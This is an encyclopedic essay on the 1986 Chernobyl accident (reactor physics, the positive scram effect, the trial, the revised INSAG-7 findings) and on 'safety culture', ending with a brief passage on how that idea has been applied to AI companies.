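# The Chernobyl disaster as a precedent in debates about AI risk

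## The reactor and the night of 25–26 April 1986

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, during a test of a backup safety measure. The disaster often comes up in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports this warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of one AI company privately regards a disaster on that scale as the best case, because it would get governments to regulate AI. Others draw a lesson from the accident about how companies should test dangerous machines.

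How far either comparison holds depends on what went wrong, which takes some physics to explain. The main technical source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), or INSAG-7, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and written by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the IAEA's head. INSAG-7 includes a far more detailed 1991 report by a Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg.

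### The chain reaction

A nuclear reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split, or fission, releases two or three neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. When exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission, the power holds steady. Engineers describe this balance with a quantity called reactivity, which is zero in a steady reaction, positive in a growing one and negative in one that is dying out. Operators adjust reactivity with control rods, which contain a material that absorbs neutrons, so pushing the rods into the core lowers reactivity and pulling them out raises it.

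A reactor's chain reaction can be controlled because a small fraction of its neutrons are delayed. More than 99 per cent, called prompt neutrons, emerge at the instant of fission. The rest come from the decay of fission fragments, seconds or even a minute later. As long as the chain reaction depends on the delayed neutrons, power changes slowly enough for people and motors to respond. Once reactivity reaches the delayed fraction, written β, the prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction, and power can multiply many times over within a second.

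Fission also produces substances that absorb neutrons. The important one at Chernobyl was xenon-135, most of which forms hours after fission, when radioactive iodine decays. At steady power, neutrons destroy xenon about as fast as it forms. If operators cut the power, this destruction slows at once, but the iodine already present keeps decaying, so xenon builds up and suppresses the reaction, an effect called xenon poisoning. To keep the power up despite this, operators have to withdraw control rods.

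### Steam that sped the reaction up

Reactor 4 was an RBMK, a Soviet design with no close Western equivalent. Its core was a cylinder of graphite blocks, 7 m high and nearly 12 m across, with about 1,660 vertical tubes through it. The tubes held the uranium fuel, and water flowed up through them and boiled. The graphite was the moderator, which slowed neutrons to make them more likely to cause fission.

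In most power reactors the cooling water is also the moderator, so the reaction weakens when the water boils away. In an RBMK the moderator was graphite, which stayed in place when the water boiled, and the water mainly affected the reaction by absorbing neutrons. Steam absorbed fewer neutrons than the water it replaced, so the reaction sped up, producing more heat and therefore more steam. Engineers call steam bubbles "voids". The void coefficient is the change in reactivity when more of the cooling water turns to steam, and it was positive in an RBMK with well-used fuel.

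A new RBMK core had a negative void coefficient because it held about 240 extra absorbers. As the fuel burned, operators removed the absorbers and left the fuel in longer, which got more energy out of each tonne of uranium. By April 1986, Reactor 4 had only one extra absorber left. The Shteynberg commission attributed the high coefficient to this effort to economize. The design documents, however, gave the coefficient as negative.

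According to INSAG-7, reactivity in a core in routine refuelling rose by 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for every one per cent of the coolant volume that turned to steam, and a total loss of coolant added 4 to 5 β. Multiplying the first figure by 100 gives 0.020 to 0.025. If that equals 4 to 5 β, then β is about 0.005, and an increase in steam of some 20 to 25 percentage points adds one β. At that point prompt neutrons alone sustain the reaction. This calculation assumes a constant coefficient, but the real one changed with the state of the core. It was larger on the night of the accident because almost all the control rods were out. The core also held very little steam at that moment, which left a great deal of water still to boil.

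At full power a second effect hid the problem. Hotter fuel captures more neutrons, and this was enough to make the reactor as a whole resist a rise in power. At low power a given rise produced far more steam, and the reactor as a whole amplified the rise. According to the Shteynberg commission, nobody had calculated or measured the void coefficient below half power before the accident. The designers had also set no minimum operating power for the reactor.

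### Rods that first pushed the wrong way

A scram is the emergency shutdown of a reactor by inserting all its control rods. At Chernobyl, the operator triggered it with a button labelled AZ-5.

Most control rods had a length of graphite, called a displacer, hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was raised, the displacer took the place of water that would otherwise have absorbed neutrons, so moving the rod had a greater effect on the reaction. But the displacer was shorter than the core. With the rod fully raised, the displacer sat in the middle of the core, with 1.25 m of water above it and 1.25 m below.

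When such a rod started down, its absorbing part entered at the very top of the core, where it had little effect. At the bottom, the graphite displaced a column of water that had been absorbing neutrons, so reactivity in the lower core rose. This is called the positive scram effect. The rods also moved slowly, because the water in their narrow channels damped their fall to about 0.4 m a second. At that speed, the graphite took some three seconds to clear the bottom column, and full insertion took 18 seconds. Chernobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* gives 2 to 4 seconds for other reactor types.

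The size of the core made this worse. The chain reaction in one region had so little effect on distant regions that operators had to manage the core almost like several reactors. On the night of the accident, xenon had built up heavily across the middle, and the upper and lower halves were running nearly independently. A rise in reactivity at the bottom could therefore cause a runaway reaction there even while the rods were damping the reaction at the top.

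How dangerous a scram was depended on how many rods were fully out. The operating reactivity margin is a measure of this. It is the reactivity that the inserted rods hold down, counted in equivalent standard rods. Chernobyl's procedures called for 26 to 30 in normal running at full power and an immediate shutdown at 15. Calculations after the accident, which the Shteynberg commission cited, show what those numbers meant for a scram:

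| Margin when the scram began | Effect of the scram |
|---|---|
| About 30 rods | A strong cut in reactivity |
| About 15 rods | A cut of less than one β over the first six seconds |
| 7 rods | A rise in reactivity over the first eight seconds |

A low margin also raised the void coefficient. The operators knew about neither danger. They had learned to treat the margin as a way to keep the power even across the core, and their instructions did not link it to whether the emergency shutdown would work.

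### Warnings before 1986

Other people knew at least part of this. On 30 November 1975 an accident at Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK-1000, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A ministry commission that examined the design in 1976 plainly suspected more, because it asked for work on the shutdown system and on how a sudden rise in steam would affect reactivity. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, wanted an additional, faster shutdown system, but the reactors still did not have one ten years later.

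In 1982, fuel failed in Unit 1 at Chernobyl. INSAG considered this accident and the one at Leningrad signs of major weaknesses in the RBMK, and found that they had led to very limited changes at most. Chernobyl NPP lists both among the accidents that the Soviet authorities concealed, and its staff knew practically nothing about the one at Leningrad.

The most specific warning came at the end of 1983, when engineers starting up new reactors at Ignalina, in Lithuania, and at Chernobyl (Reactor 4) found the positive scram effect by experiment. That December the Kurchatov Institute wrote that a scram at reduced power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. The chief designer then told the RBMK plants that he intended to limit the number of rods operators could withdraw completely, but he never imposed the limit. It might not have been enough,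 since the Shteynberg commission calculated that it would still have allowed a margin of three to five rods.

INSAG attributes the inaction to many people's belief that the conditions for a serious positive scram would never arise, but at Chernobyl they arose "in almost every detail". Less than six weeks after the accident, the Soviet authorities announced a programme of changes to the RBMK, including extra absorbers, a higher minimum reactivity margin and a new upper stop that kept the rods partly inserted. The delay was therefore not due to a lack of remedies.

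### The test

A nuclear plant that loses its outside electricity supply still needs power for the pumps that cool the core. Diesel generators provide it, but not instantly. The RBMK's chief designer had proposed using the turbine to fill the gap. A heavy turbine keeps spinning for a while after its steam supply stops, and its generator can power the pumps as it slows. Staff should have proved that this worked before Reactor 4 entered service in December 1983, but they had not. Trials at the plant from 1982 onwards had been unsatisfactory. In the most recent trial, in 1985, the voltage fell too quickly, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The plant now had new voltage regulators to test.

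The test was planned for a scheduled maintenance shutdown in April 1986. Operators would lower the reactor to about 700 MW of heat, a little over a fifth of its full 3,200 MW, shut off the steam to the turbine and record the generator's output. The Shteynberg commission saw nothing wrong with the idea but objected to treating the test as purely electrical, because the test changed the power supply to essential equipment and interfered with protection systems. The commission read the rules of the time as not requiring the plant's managers to get approval for such a test from the designers or the regulator.

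Operators began to lower the power at 01:06 on 25 April and reached half power before 04:00. At 14:00 they blocked the emergency core cooling system, as the test programme required, so that it would not inject water during the test. At the same hour the grid controller in Kiev asked the plant to keep supplying electricity, and the reactor stayed at half power for nine more hours with the cooling system still blocked. INSAG concluded that blocking the system had no effect on the accident, but it criticised those who left a vital safety system off for so long. The delay moved the test to the night shift.

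The power reduction resumed at 23:10. At 00:28, with the reactor at about 500 MW, an operator switched from one automatic control system to another and power collapsed to 30 MW, about one per cent of full power. Accounts still differ on whether the operator or the equipment was at fault. Xenon built up because the core had too few neutrons to destroy it. The crew pulled out control rods to compensate, and by 01:03 they had steadied the reactor at 200 MW.

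The operators went ahead with the test at 200 MW. INSAG believed that they did so because they could not get back to 700 MW, and that they "did not stop and think". Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, gave a different account in a reply to INSAG-7 in Nuclear Engineering International. He said he had chosen 700 MW when drafting the programme because he expected to check some steam valves beforehand, and that 200 MW was enough for the turbine and within the regulations. The Shteynberg commission thought the accident might not have happened at 700 MW, but conceded that nobody had done the studies to confirm this. Dyatlov denied that the reactor had any safe power level.

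At 01:03 and 01:07 the crew started two standby pumps, as the programme required, bringing the total to eight. The stronger flow left less steam in the core. Because the void coefficient was positive, less steam meant less reactivity, so still more rods had to come out. At 01:22:30 the margin was about eight rods, though investigators only calculated this afterwards. The water entering the core was within a few degrees of boiling.

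At 01:23:04 the crew shut off the steam to the turbine, and the four of the eight pumps that ran on its generator began to slow. At 01:23:40 the reactor operator pressed AZ-5. Three seconds later alarms signalled that the power was too high and rising too fast. Estimates in Nuclear Engineering International put the peak at 140 to 400 times full power. Fuel broke up and met the water, which flashed to steam and burst the tubes. The space around the core could withstand the rupture of about two tubes at once. Far more failed, and the pressure threw up the roughly 2,000-tonne cover plate, tearing the remaining tubes apart and jamming the rods partway down. A second explosion, probably of hydrogen, followed within seconds. The operating log for 01:24 records "severe shocks" and rods that had stopped short of the bottom.

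### What the operators could see

The operating reactivity margin was the most important number that night, but INSAG thought it likely that the operator did not know it during the critical part of the test. The equipment that calculated it stood about 50 m from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a result. Its designers had meant it for steady operation, and it was also unreliable at the time. No alarm sounded and no automatic system shut the reactor down when the margin fell too low.

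Other instruments were little better at 200 MW. The automatic controls that used detectors inside the core worked only above 10 per cent of full power. Below that, operators relied on detectors outside the core, which were all mounted at mid-height and could not show whether the power was concentrated high or low. The operators needed this information because power in the two halves of the core was diverging. INSAG estimated that an operator in such conditions might have to make up to 1,000 adjustments an hour, relying largely on experience and intuition, but these operators had almost no experience of running a xenon-poisoned reactor at low power.

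They also worked in an industry where, according to the Shteynberg commission, bonuses and penalties encouraged staff to choose production when it conflicted with safety, and where there was a "long standing habit" of reaching the set goal at any cost. The commission believed that this habit played a part that night. It inferred this from how the plants worked and offered no direct evidence of what the individuals were thinking, but the inference fits what they did. The night crew took over a test that was running nine hours late, lost the planned power level, recovered only part of it, and carried on despite several good reasons to stop. Several of their actions turned out not to have broken any rule.

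### What started the surge

Investigators agree that the void coefficient made the surge so violent, but they disagree about what started it. In one account, the slowing pumps did. Reduced water flow produced more steam, which increased reactivity, and the scram either came too late or added to a surge already under way. In the other account, nothing was wrong until the operator pressed AZ-5, the scram button, and the control rods started the surge as they entered the core.

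The plant's records suggest that the scram triggered the accident. The flow of water fell by only 10 to 15 per cent in the 35 seconds after the steam stopped. The Shteynberg commission found no increase in power during that time, and nothing that required the staff or the automatic systems to intervene. The Kurchatov Institute compared 13 proposed causes with the recorded data, including sabotage, a burst pipe and pump failure, and found that only the effect of the graphite displacers fit. Dyatlov, who was in the control room, wrote that the operator pressed the button in calm circumstances because the work was finished. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the plant's data are consistent with his account, and Chernobyl NPP also describes pressing the button as a routine shutdown with no alarm showing. If this is right, cancelling the test at the last moment would not have prevented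 the accident, since the crew would have shut the reactor down with the same button.

Simulations of the scram cast doubt on this account. Three Soviet models produced peaks of about 3.5, 9 and 80 times the starting power, and none reproduced the alarms at three seconds. Specialists at the institute that had designed the reactor concluded that the rods alone would not have damaged the fuel, and looked for a further cause, such as steam in the pumps. Dyatlov pointed out that the recorder logged whole seconds, so the true interval before the alarms could have been nearly four. The models also cannot rule out the scram as the cause, because their results were extremely sensitive to the starting conditions. In one model, varying the initial distribution of power by 20 per cent changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached the point of destruction from 5 to 40, and the loss of three or four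 was enough to wreck the reactor.

INSAG called the insertion of the rods the most likely final event, but added that the truth "may never be known for certain". It thought the answer hardly mattered, because the defect existed and could have caused the accident, and people had known about it for years.

### The toll

Two workers died from the explosion, and 28 people, including firefighters, died of acute radiation sickness within about three months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*. Some counts add a man who died of a coronary thrombosis at the time. Doctors confirmed radiation sickness in 134 people, and 19 more workers died between 1987 and 2004, not necessarily from radiation. The later toll is much less certain. The UN's scientific committee on radiation reported in 2018 that about 20,000 people who were 18 or younger in 1986 had developed thyroid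 cancer by 2015. It attributed roughly a quarter of those cases to the accident, with a range from 7 to 50 per cent. Of the cases diagnosed up to 2005, 15 were fatal. The association, which represents the nuclear industry, stresses the committee's finding of no other major effect on public health. Projections of eventual cancer deaths are much higher. A 2005 study by UN agencies and the affected governments projected up to 4,000 among the most exposed groups, and a 2006 Greenpeace report projected about 93,000. These projections depend on assumptions about the harm that small doses do to very large populations. Nobody can check them by counting cases, because the extra cancers could not be distinguished from those that would occur anyway.

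## Secrecy, the trial and the revised official explanation, 1986–1992

### The first days

Nikolay Karpan, an engineer in the plant's nuclear safety department, heard about the accident at four in the morning, when a relative rang to ask what had happened. His head of department was still at home, and nobody had told him either. They reached the plant's bunker at eight. In a memoir that Imanaka (2013) published in *Historical review of nuclear disasters during the process of nuclear development program*, Karpan recalled that the senior managers seemed stunned and that no one there could explain what had happened, how many casualties there were or how much radiation to expect.

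A government commission began work that evening in Pripyat, the city of 50,000 where the plant's workers lived. The evacuation did not start until the following afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. Officials defended the delay by saying that radiation had not reached dangerous levels on the first day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Public Trial Set for Chernobyl Officials*.

The Soviet authorities at first announced nothing to the outside world. On the morning of 28 April, monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 km from Chernobyl, detected radioactivity, and the Swedish government began asking where it came from. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences. The May Day parades went ahead, including the one in Kiev, about 110 km south of the burning reactor.

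Helicopter crews had meanwhile started dropping sand, lead, clay and boron on the reactor, some 5,000 tonnes in all. The IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, credited this with reducing the release of radioactivity. According to Imanaka, later investigation showed that the material had missed the core. Imanaka thinks the release ended around 6 May because the graphite had burned out. The authorities eventually evacuated 135,000 people. It came out only three years later that areas 200 to 300 km away were also heavily contaminated, which led to a resettlement programme for about 270,000 more people.

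### Vienna, August 1986

The Soviet government was more forthcoming with foreign experts. On 9 May it told the head of the IAEA that it was willing to share information, and from 25 to 29 August more than 500 specialists from 62 countries met in Vienna to hear its account. Valery Legasov, a chemist from the Kurchatov Institute, led the Soviet delegation, which attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations by the plant's staff.

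The delegation disclosed some of the design's flaws. Its 382-page report described how steam sped up the reaction and listed planned changes to the other RBMKs, including more and longer control rods and richer fuel. Some analysts suspected that the designers had knowingly given up some safety to hold down costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. But the delegation left out the positive scram effect. Western analysts seem to have been the first to raise it in public. Some had found it difficult to reproduce the surge using only the void coefficient, as the Soviet scientists' account required, so they looked for another cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987, at another conference in Vienna.

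INSAG drafted INSAG-1 in the week after the 1986 meeting. The report praised the Soviet presentation as frank and open, and attributed the accident to "a remarkable range of human errors" and rule violations, made worse by features of the reactor. But it warned that some details would probably prove wrong. INSAG admitted in INSAG-7 that it had found the Soviet explanation plausible, had not tried to develop alternatives, and had lacked the evidence to examine the procedures that the operators were said to have broken.

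The Soviet leadership already had a different explanation. Nikolai Shteynberg, who later led the Soviet reinvestigation, told Nuclear Engineering International that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had discussed the accident that summer and stressed crude errors by the reactor's designers. The Kurchatov Institute, which prepared the Vienna report, had concluded by June that the control rods set off the surge. Shteynberg says he still does not know why the delegation did not say this, but he assumes that the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, the secretive body that ran the Soviet nuclear programme, persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

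Documents support at least part of this. After the Vienna meeting, the Kurchatov Institute approved its report comparing the 13 proposed causes. The report repeated the official sentence about improbable violations but added a clause about deficiencies in the reactor and its control rods.

### The trial

The trial opened on 7 July 1987 in the town of Chernobyl, about 18 km from the reactor. All six defendants faced charges of violating safety rules. The prosecution also charged Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's director, with abuse of power. It accused Dyatlov, who had run the test, of sending four subordinates to inspect the burning reactor without warning them about the radiation. On the first day the court heard a government commission's report that Dyatlov and the chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, had acted without proper authority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *6 Go on Trial in Chernobyl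 Disaster*.

Three weeks later the judge gave Bryukhanov, Fomin and Dyatlov ten years each in labour camps. Boris Rogozhkin, the shift chief, got five years. Alexander Kovalenko, who was in charge of Reactor 4, got three, and Yuri Laushkin, a senior engineer, got two. The judge said Bryukhanov bore the greatest blame. According to the Soviet news agency Tass, he had known radiation was dangerously high but had not ordered an immediate evacuation of the plant and the city. Bryukhanov, Fomin and Dyatlov accepted professional responsibility but denied any crime, and the other three pleaded innocent.

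It is hard to establish how the court treated evidence about the reactor's design. Although Tass called the trial public, the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Director, 2 Aides Get 10 Years in Labor Camp* reported that the court heard 51 witnesses but did not publish their testimony, and admitted foreign reporters only for the opening day and the verdict.

Such evidence did exist. Investigators showed Bryukhanov a letter from a Kurchatov Institute expert about dangerous design faults, according to *The Man Blamed for Chernobyl*, from the popular history site History Hit. They had also collected the operating logs that Shteynberg later relied on. Yet no designer was on trial. Soviet officials said that at least three more trials would follow, of people at higher levels who had failed to supervise the nuclear programme properly. The CIA's *USSR* (1987), an analysis written days before the trial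 opened, predicted that the sentences would be stiff and that the Soviet public would probably not believe that only the accused were to blame.

### Shteynberg's inquiry

Shteynberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl and had restarted its surviving reactors before he moved to the Soviet nuclear regulator in Moscow. In 1989 he told the regulator's chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that he and his colleagues had information that contradicted the Vienna report. One reason for suspicion was that the authorities had modified every RBMK in the country since the accident, which was odd if the operators had caused it. One of the regulator's inspectors, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, had also concluded that the designers had flagrantly broken nuclear safety rules. Malyshev agreed to an inquiry but warned that it could have serious political consequences, and he insisted that it use only verified information. He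 formally set up the commission on 27 February 1990.

The Kurchatov Institute and NIKIET, which had designed the reactor, refused to give the commission the data recorded by the reactor's instruments, and the commission could not get the operating logs from them either. It found both at the Soviet Supreme Court, with the evidence from the criminal case. The papers were radioactive and were kept in a separate room, and the court's deputy chairman let the commission read and copy them there.

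Shteynberg had an interest in the outcome, since he was reviewing the conduct of people from his former plant. Several things suggest that this did not decide his commission's conclusions. By his account, specialists from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building did most of the important technical studies, some of them at his request. The commission also listed rules that the operators had broken. In 1991, senior figures from NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute signed a separate report that, according to Shteynberg, did not differ from his in principle. The IAEA printed both reports as annexes to INSAG-7 in 1992.

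The commission also looked at whether the Chernobyl staff were unusual. Soviet psychologists had studied them before and after the accident and found a stable group, fairly typical of staff at nuclear plants. This counted against explanations that relied on the staff being exceptionally reckless.

### The charges of 1986 and the findings of 1992

Investigators could check the charges one by one against the logs and the plant's written procedures. The table compares the main charges in INSAG-1 with INSAG's conclusions in INSAG-7. A trip is an automatic shutdown, and the steam drums are the vessels in which steam separated from water.

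| Charge in 1986 | Was it a violation? | Did it matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 MW | No. No such limit existed. | Yes. The reactor was unstable at low power, and INSAG thought there should have been a limit. |
| Blocking the emergency core cooling | Not in principle. The chief engineer could authorise it, and did. | Not to the accident, but leaving it blocked for hours showed a poor attitude to safety. |
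| Blocking the turbine trip that "would have saved the reactor" | No. Procedures required this at low power. | No. The trip would have inserted the same rods and might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier. |
| Disabling the steam-drum protection | Partly. The crew failed to reset the water-level protection, but their pressure setting was allowed. | No. A second level of protection stayed on. |
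| Running with too low a reactivity margin | Yes. | Yes, but for a different reason: it made the emergency shutdown itself dangerous. |

Errors got into the first report because INSAG relied on what Soviet experts told it in conversation during the week after the Vienna meeting. For example, the report accused the operators of breaking a 700 MW limit that the Soviet authorities introduced only after the accident.

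INSAG and the Shteynberg commission differed slightly on the disconnection of the emergency cooling system. The crew's instructions contradicted each other, since a section of the operating procedures required the system to be ready but a different document let the chief engineer authorise disconnecting it. The commission relied on the operating procedures and counted the disconnection as a violation.

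The revised explanation changed the account of what the operators knew about the reactivity margin, as well as what they did. According to INSAG-1, an operator obtained a computer printout just before the test showing that too many control rods were out, and carried on regardless. The Shteynberg commission found that the computer had only recorded the reactor's condition on tape. If so, the crew never had the figure for the margin, so they did not ignore a clear warning.

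This does not clear the operators completely. INSAG thought the operator was probably aware that the margin was falling. The margin had also been below the 15-rod limit for more than six hours on the morning of 25 April. The rules required a shutdown at that level, and the commission assumed that staff had deliberately broken them.

### What INSAG still held against the operators

INSAG did not retract its first report, and it still considered the operators' critical actions badly judged. It most harshly criticised the decision to change the test on the spot. Some people had written to INSAG that testing at 200 MW was acceptable because no rule forbade it. INSAG replied that the crew should have stopped when they could not carry out the test as written, so that others could work out calmly whether a changed test was safe. Muellner (2019), in *Three Decades after Chernobyl*, is more sympathetic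 to the crew but agrees that the test should not have been changed without an analysis, even by Dyatlov, who wrote the programme.

INSAG also criticised the position of the rods. A reactor with nearly all its rods at the top cannot shut down quickly, even if the rods have no design fault. INSAG thought any responsible operator should know this instinctively.

The Shteynberg commission described how a crew could have reached the same danger while following the rules, which is a good reason not to rest the whole case on these points. In its example, the reactor is at full power with a permitted margin of 26 rods when an automatic system cuts the power to 200–300 MW. The procedures allowed the reactor to stay at that power. Within about an hour, xenon could have brought the margin below 15 rods, and any attempt to shut the reactor down, by hand or automatically, could then have caused a similar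 accident. A fault elsewhere in the plant might therefore have created the same dangerous state that the improvised test created on 26 April.

### The designers and the regulator

INSAG-7 called it reprehensible that a known defect had gone uncorrected for so long. It also found that the plant's design fell well short of the Soviet Union's own safety standards at the time. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from those standards and get the regulator's permission for each. The safety documents for Reactor 4 contained no such list, so officially there were no departures and nobody had to compensate for them. The authorities approved the plant anyway. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which was also responsible for the reactor's design. INSAG-7 concluded that the regulator was not independent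 and could not resist pressure to produce electricity.

The Shteynberg commission went further. It argued that the design had predetermined how severe the accident would be, and that the operators' violations resulted largely from poor and contradictory instructions, which in turn came from the poor design. It objected especially to the designers giving people jobs that belonged to automatic equipment. The water-level protection in the steam drums, for example, had two settings. Automatic switching between them could have shut the reactor down unnecessarily, so the designers told operators to switch by hand when an alarm appeared. The steam-drum violation in the table was a failure to make this switch.

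How much the designers knew is still disputed. Muellner gives more weight to honest error. The designers' calculations had shown that a fuel channel completely full of steam would weaken the reaction, and calculations in 1980 and 1985 that indicated the opposite did not get proper attention. Muellner suspects that the designers did not understand how much the reactivity margin mattered, because otherwise they would have displayed it prominently. Shteynberg says they knew about the void coefficient before the first RBMK started up and did practically nothing.

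The documents support Shteynberg for the years just before the accident, though not necessarily for the 1960s. NIKIET's own reports from 1977 and 1980 recorded void effects of about +5 β at Leningrad and Chernobyl. The chief designer also wrote to the plants about the rods in 1984. The designers therefore knew of both hazards, even if, as the commission itself said, they never worked out how bad the consequences could be.

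Shteynberg attributes the inaction to money. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power so that it could export more oil and gas. It could not mass-produce the heavy steel vessels that its other main reactor type needed, but it could easily make RBMK parts. His commission's history of the plant is consistent with this explanation. Planners had compared three reactor types for Chernobyl and rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries approved a gas-cooled reactor in 1968 but switched to the RBMK the next year because its equipment was easier to get.

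### Why the first version lasted

The Vienna account came out within months of the accident, when the world was paying attention. Far fewer people were still following the subject by 1992, and INSAG-7 circulated mainly among specialists. Shteynberg also thinks the first version is easier to believe, because anyone can understand operators breaking the rules, while the corrected version requires people to accept that the shutdown button made the reactor's power soar. He compares it to a car that speeds up when the driver brakes and turns off the engine.

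Experts helped the original explanation persist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its analysis in 1987, before the correction, and Muellner found that in 2002 the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency still largely attributed the accident to operator error. An author who relies on the general literature will therefore probably repeat that explanation. The long prison sentences for Fomin and Dyatlov made it more convincing.

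It also suited the nuclear industry in the West. Its representatives had to reassure the public that nothing similar could happen at home, so they pointed to the peculiarities of the RBMK and the mistakes of Soviet operators. Muellner thinks this excused other countries too easily, because Western plants have also kept running while experts investigated warnings about their design. One such warning was that water without enough dissolved boron, a neutron absorber, might enter the core of a pressurised water reactor after a small leak and cause a power surge. The concern turned out to be unfounded, but the reactors had kept running before anyone knew that.

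## Safety culture, from nuclear plants to AI companies

Only the Soviet Union had reactors like the one at Chernobyl, so most of the world's nuclear engineers had little use for lessons about its control rods, but lessons about how people had run the plant could apply anywhere. INSAG named this side of the accident "safety culture" in its 1986 report, INSAG-1.

### INSAG's definition

The term "safety culture" spread before anyone had properly defined it. In 1988 INSAG described it as the "personal dedication and accountability" of everyone whose work affects the safety of a nuclear plant, which made it mostly a matter of individual character. Readers asked for a definition clear enough to check a real plant against, and INSAG responded with the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), known as INSAG-4.

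INSAG defined safety culture as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. Serious issues therefore take precedence over production, but staff need not treat every minor fault as an emergency. Because the definition covers organisations as well as the people in them, a plant with conscientious staff can still have a poor safety culture.

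INSAG started with governments and the heads of companies. It said governments should give regulators enough money, staff and legal power, and protect them from interference. Companies that run reactors should publicly commit to putting safety before production when the two conflict. Large organisations should also have internal units that monitor safety and report to senior management.

Managers have to turn these policies into daily practice. INSAG wanted them to make clear who was responsible for what, to teach staff what their mistakes could lead to, and not to reward output alone. They should treat errors mainly as something to learn from. They could discipline people for gross negligence, but not in a way that encouraged staff to hide mistakes. Tests needed particular care, including a systematic independent review, which the rules at Chernobyl had apparently not required for the turbine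 test.

Individual workers should question what they are doing, work carefully and keep each other informed. Before starting a task, they should ask what could go wrong and what they would do about it. If a problem comes up, they should stop and think, and get help if they need it.

INSAG expected every organisation to reply that it already did all this, so it added some 140 questions to help them check. One is whether staff "stop and think when facing an unforeseen situation". Another is what an operator would do if a step in a written procedure looked like a mistake. Research organisations should ask how people report new information that might invalidate an earlier safety analysis, and where they can appeal if the first report has no effect. The engineers who found the positive scram effect in 1983 did report it, but they seem to have had nowhere to appeal when nothing happened.

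### Designers and regulators

Most of the questions in INSAG-4 are about running plants. It has 105 for operating organisations and only 8 for design organisations, because INSAG thought human performance affected safety most directly at the plant. INSAG published this list before it revised its account of the accident.

In INSAG-7, the following year, it applied the idea much more widely, finding safety culture as deficient in the design, manufacture and regulation of Soviet nuclear plants as in their control rooms. Soviet regulations already contained many of the requirements of a good safety culture, but nobody enforced them. The head of the IAEA wrote in a foreword that the Soviet Union had not acted on the lessons of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, such as the need for better operator training and systematic study of operating experience.

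Engineers had already found the worst of the RBMK's design faults by 1983, so finding them was not the main difficulty. INSAG believed that a competent independent review would surely have revealed the faults, but a review would have helped only if the reviewers could keep a reactor shut until someone fixed it.

### Objections to the idea

Safety researchers have criticised the term "safety culture", partly for being vague. INSAG itself admitted in 1991 that there was no consensus on what the term meant. The IAEA (1998) said the definition was widely known but conceded that nobody had adequately summarised how to apply it.

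Inspectors cannot see attitudes, so INSAG proposed looking at how they affect what people do. Inspectors can count some of the results, such as unplanned shutdowns, outstanding repairs and the time that safety systems spend out of service. Chernobyl's staff were doing badly on the last of these before the explosion, because they had left the emergency cooling system blocked for more than 11 hours. The IAEA has since produced a tool that organisations can use to set goals and measure their progress, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA launches tool for enhancing safety culture*. But some of INSAG's questions remain hard to answer objectively. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether control room staff show "a watchful and alert attitude at all times".

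Circular reasoning is a more serious problem. After an accident, investigators find careless behaviour, conclude that the culture was poor, and then give the poor culture as the cause. They might well have found the same behaviour at plants that never had an accident. INSAG was open to this criticism because it attributed the accident to deficient safety culture while assuming that Chernobyl's practices were typical of Soviet nuclear plants. If they were, culture explains at most why such an accident was likely to happen somewhere, but not why it happened at Chernobyl.

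One reply is that people can study a culture before an accident happens. *Nuclear Safety Culture*, from nuclearsafety.info, recommends a method from Edgar Schein, a scholar of organisations, which involves looking for conflicts between what an organisation says it values and what it does, and then finding their causes. An inspector could have done this in the Soviet Union in 1985. The authorities had approved Reactor 4 without any list of its departures from Soviet safety standards, and the chief designer had announced a limit on withdrawn control rods but never imposed it.

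The term "safety culture" can also lead people to blame attitudes for a design fault. INSAG coined it in its first report on Chernobyl, which based its diagnosis of the operators' attitudes partly on violations that never happened. The control rods would have been unsafe however careful the crew was.

INSAG-7 also treats the designers' failure to fix a known defect as poor safety culture. This is fairer to the operators, but it makes the term even broader, since almost any failure by anyone in the industry could qualify. Safety culture is more useful as a list of things to check at a particular organisation than as an explanation of an accident.

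### A nuclear model for AI companies

The idea of safety culture spread beyond nuclear power. In a foreword for the IAEA (2002), the agency's head wrote that it had been vital to discussions of safety in many industries over the previous decade.

David Robinson applied similar thinking to AI in October 2026, when he resigned from OpenAI's safety team and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports that Robinson, who had led the team's work on transparency, wrote that the company's "culture is broken". He thought OpenAI had done well by trial and error, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards, but he argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures were growing as AI became more capable. Newtalk's *OpenAI前工程師：AI業應效法核電廠採多重安全防護* (2026) reports that he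 blamed the recent errors on how quickly and flexibly staff worked.

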